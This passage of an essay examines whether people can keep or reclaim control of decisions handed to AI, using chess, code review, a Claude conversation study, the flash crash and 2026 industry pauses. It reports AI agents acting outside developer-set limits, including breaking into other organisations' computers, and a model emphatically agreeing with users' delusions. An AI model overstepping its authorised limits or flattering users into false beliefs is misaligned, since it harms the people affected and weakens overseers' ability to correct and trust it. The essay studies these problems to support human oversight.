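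All those draws don't prove that people contribute nothing, since two excellent teams would also draw. But other evidence also suggests that people contribute little or nothing. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine playing alone came first and the best team of human and machine came third. Shoresh still found a high potential for teamwork in simulations that paired the engine Leela with Maia, a program that imitates human moves. But he also trained a network to recognise which of the two had the advantage in a position, so a machine may be able to choose between them too. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, mapped 84 groups of recent chess studies and found that collaboration between people and AI was among the less explored subjects.

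A correspondence chess player can still overrule the engine on every move, but doing so now usually loses half a point. Companies could end up in the same position, with managers free to reject an AI system's decisions but losing money whenever they do.

### Approval without comment

The experiments mostly give people time to look at each answer, but in a company AI can produce more work than anyone has time to check. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before accepting them. The firm nearly reached its target in the tenth month, by which time it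 labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. Review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
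| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of pull requests that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%, but there were three times as many pull requests, so people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many as before. The share fell because they couldn't keep up, not because they became lazier, and they approved most of the additional pull requests without a comment.

He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The firm did not undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are coarse and miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The firm was also unusually well placed, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects. Still, the case is an example, in an ordinary business, of the reduced supervision that Christiano predicted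 when he imagined a few managers overseeing vast numbers of machine workers.

He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. Rules would then replace some human vetoes. Writing these rules requires someone who knows which parts of the program can do serious damage, but it takes far less time than reading every change.

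### Users who approve of bad advice

A principal can also lose the ability to judge by relying on the agent's opinion of its own field, of other people or of right and wrong. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Someone deciding whether to support a building project might come to believe that a forest full of rare species is scrubland. Or they might value the forest but send in an AI-written comment that doesn't say so.

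By this definition, relying on AI is not disempowering in itself. Sailors who forgot how to navigate by the stars once they had GPS lost a skill, but they could still go where they wanted. Deference, such as a patient following a doctor's advice, is not disempowering in itself either.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Typically, a user claimed to be persecuted or to have a divine mission, and Claude emphatically agreed. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Some users immediately regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, but most of those who acted on false beliefs continued to believe them.

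Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Developers use such ratings to train later models, so this is a problem for the child's third test, in which the applicant who pleases the most gets the job. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues found that even a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the riskier reply a higher score.

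Among conversations that users had rated, risky ones also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who send in ratings may have changed. An AI model classified the conversations, and more than 95% of its classifications were within one level of a human's, which is not a very strict test on a four-level scale. The researchers saw only single conversations and couldn't tell what most people did afterwards, so they probably undercounted the actual harm.

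The study concerns private lives more than institutions, but two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper and see a connection between the two. People will probably have to compete with other people who use AI before they have to compete with independent AI systems. If those users win business while acting on values that aren't quite their own, the economy could drift away from what people want even while people still hold every job.

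### Markets that machines already run

For many years, programs in financial markets have traded with each other faster than people can follow. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour, an event known as the flash crash. The staffs of the two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

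At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. The program was designed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If the firms' trading raised the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program would go from selling 900 a minute to selling 4,500, although no new buyers had appeared. At the peak, the high-speed firms traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds and ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

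At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software detected the danger and stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. Trading in individual shares took longer to settle. Many firms' systems had shut themselves off when prices moved too sharply, and staff had to decide whether it was safe to resume. Meanwhile, so few buyers were left that some shares sold for a cent. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash.

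How much the one large order mattered is still disputed. Navinder Sarao, a trader based near London, pleaded guilty in 2016 to manipulating the same market with orders he meant to cancel, and American prosecutors said he had contributed to the crash. Whatever the cause, nobody could have vetoed individual trades when nearly 2,000 contracts were trading every second.

The selling program failed Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition because it did not respond to the fund's reasons. The fund wanted protection at a reasonable price, and a human trader would have slowed down when the buyers ran out. The program did not take price into account, and it sped up. The market as a whole failed the tracing condition. The fund's staff had chosen the 9% rule and could answer for it, but the crash came from many firms' programs reacting to each other, and nobody could understand or answer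 for all of them together.

The five-second halt did much better on both counts. It was triggered because prices were falling after buyers had vanished, which people considered a reason to stop, and the exchange that designed it could explain and defend it. Long before the crash, people had decided at their own speed when trading should halt, and the software only carried out that decision.

Regulators soon added longer halts. From June 2010, trading in many large companies' shares stopped for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. In March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States, a 7% fall in the main share index stopped the whole stock market for 15 minutes on four days. Fifteen minutes is enough time for people to read the news, talk to each other and change their programs' instructions.

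Trading halts work partly because they apply to everyone. When individual firms stopped trading on their own in 2010, they left the market to those that didn't, and prices got worse. A halt is also easy to undo, and investors can manage without a stock exchange for 15 minutes, since they already do so overnight.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have stopped some of their own work too. During 2026 AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside the limits their developers had set, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment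 and security efforts* (August 2026).

OpenAI went further in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that the company stopped other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the tasks it was authorised to do.

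These decisions are evidence that people can stop systems that outperform them at many things. OpenAI's managers only needed to see that the model had overstepped and have the authority to stop the work. They didn't have to match its abilities or understand exactly why it overstepped. They also acted against their company's commercial interest, which counts against the view that competition will override every safeguard.

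Stopping was relatively easy, though, because the companies were mostly pausing training and testing on computers they controlled, which mainly caused delay. A company that switched off the system scheduling surgeries at a thousand hospitals would leave patients waiting the same morning. No one has reported that the models tried to prevent the pauses, either, so the episode is a poor test of Sparrow's worry about a system that nobody can overrule.

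Rivals also continued developing AI. On 30 September, within a week of OpenAI's broadest pause, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon as its new leading model. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that voluntary industry pauses could not change the race between states for AI. The 2026 pauses, which changed what two companies did for some weeks, are consistent with that claim.

Anthropic had already changed its own rules to allow for this problem. In February it dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that under the new policy the company would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Six months later, it paused some training without any such pledge. But suspending certain training environments for a few weeks sets a company back much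 less than halting a model's development while a competitor catches up, and the old pledge mattered most in the second case.

A developer can still benefit from a model it keeps from the public. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. The model may have written them before the September pause.

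Hendrycks and colleagues rely more on deterrence than on promises. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Such a threat might stop a project that its own managers would not stop. But it doesn't help people who depend on the data centre, since an attack would be another way for them to lose a service they can't replace.

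### What it takes to reverse a hand-off

Whether people can take a decision back from AI depends on how they would manage without it. The software firm that He and colleagues studied could probably manage, because its developers had written most of the code themselves only a year before. If they gave up AI tools, their output might fall by about half, back to its earlier level, and the firm would lose some business. The firm could also keep using AI and bring back human review. At the volume of April 2026, people would have to comment on nearly twice as many pull requests to bring the share with human comments back to 39%.

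Taking decisions back gets harder over time. If a tenth of the people who know the old way of working leave each year and nobody replaces them, about half remain after seven years and an eighth after twenty. The code they once understood will also have changed. A company may not notice the loss, since it gets good results as long as the AI system works.

People can recover lost skills if someone funds the training. The US Naval Academy had stopped teaching its students to navigate by the stars but resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. The navy still used GPS every day and wanted a backup. Restoring the skill took little effort because the method was in books, some instructors still knew it, and the students needed only a few hours of lessons. Relearning how to run a national freight network would take far longer.

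To take decisions back from an AI system, an organisation needs enough trained people to make the urgent ones. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day for a power company, and people used to need 100 staff to make them. If one decision in ten is urgent, ten trained people could keep the power on while engineers repaired the system or switched to another. The company would lose money every day, but it could stop using the system. Two trained people could make only a fifth of the urgent decisions, so the company would have to keep the system running, whatever its emergency plan or the law required.

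Competition discourages power companies from keeping those ten. They cost money and produce nothing in a normal year, so a rival without them can charge less. A rule that applied to every power company would remove that disadvantage, just as a trading halt removes the advantage of being the last to stop. The regulator could check compliance without understanding the AI systems, by making each company switch its system off for a day and seeing what its people could still do.
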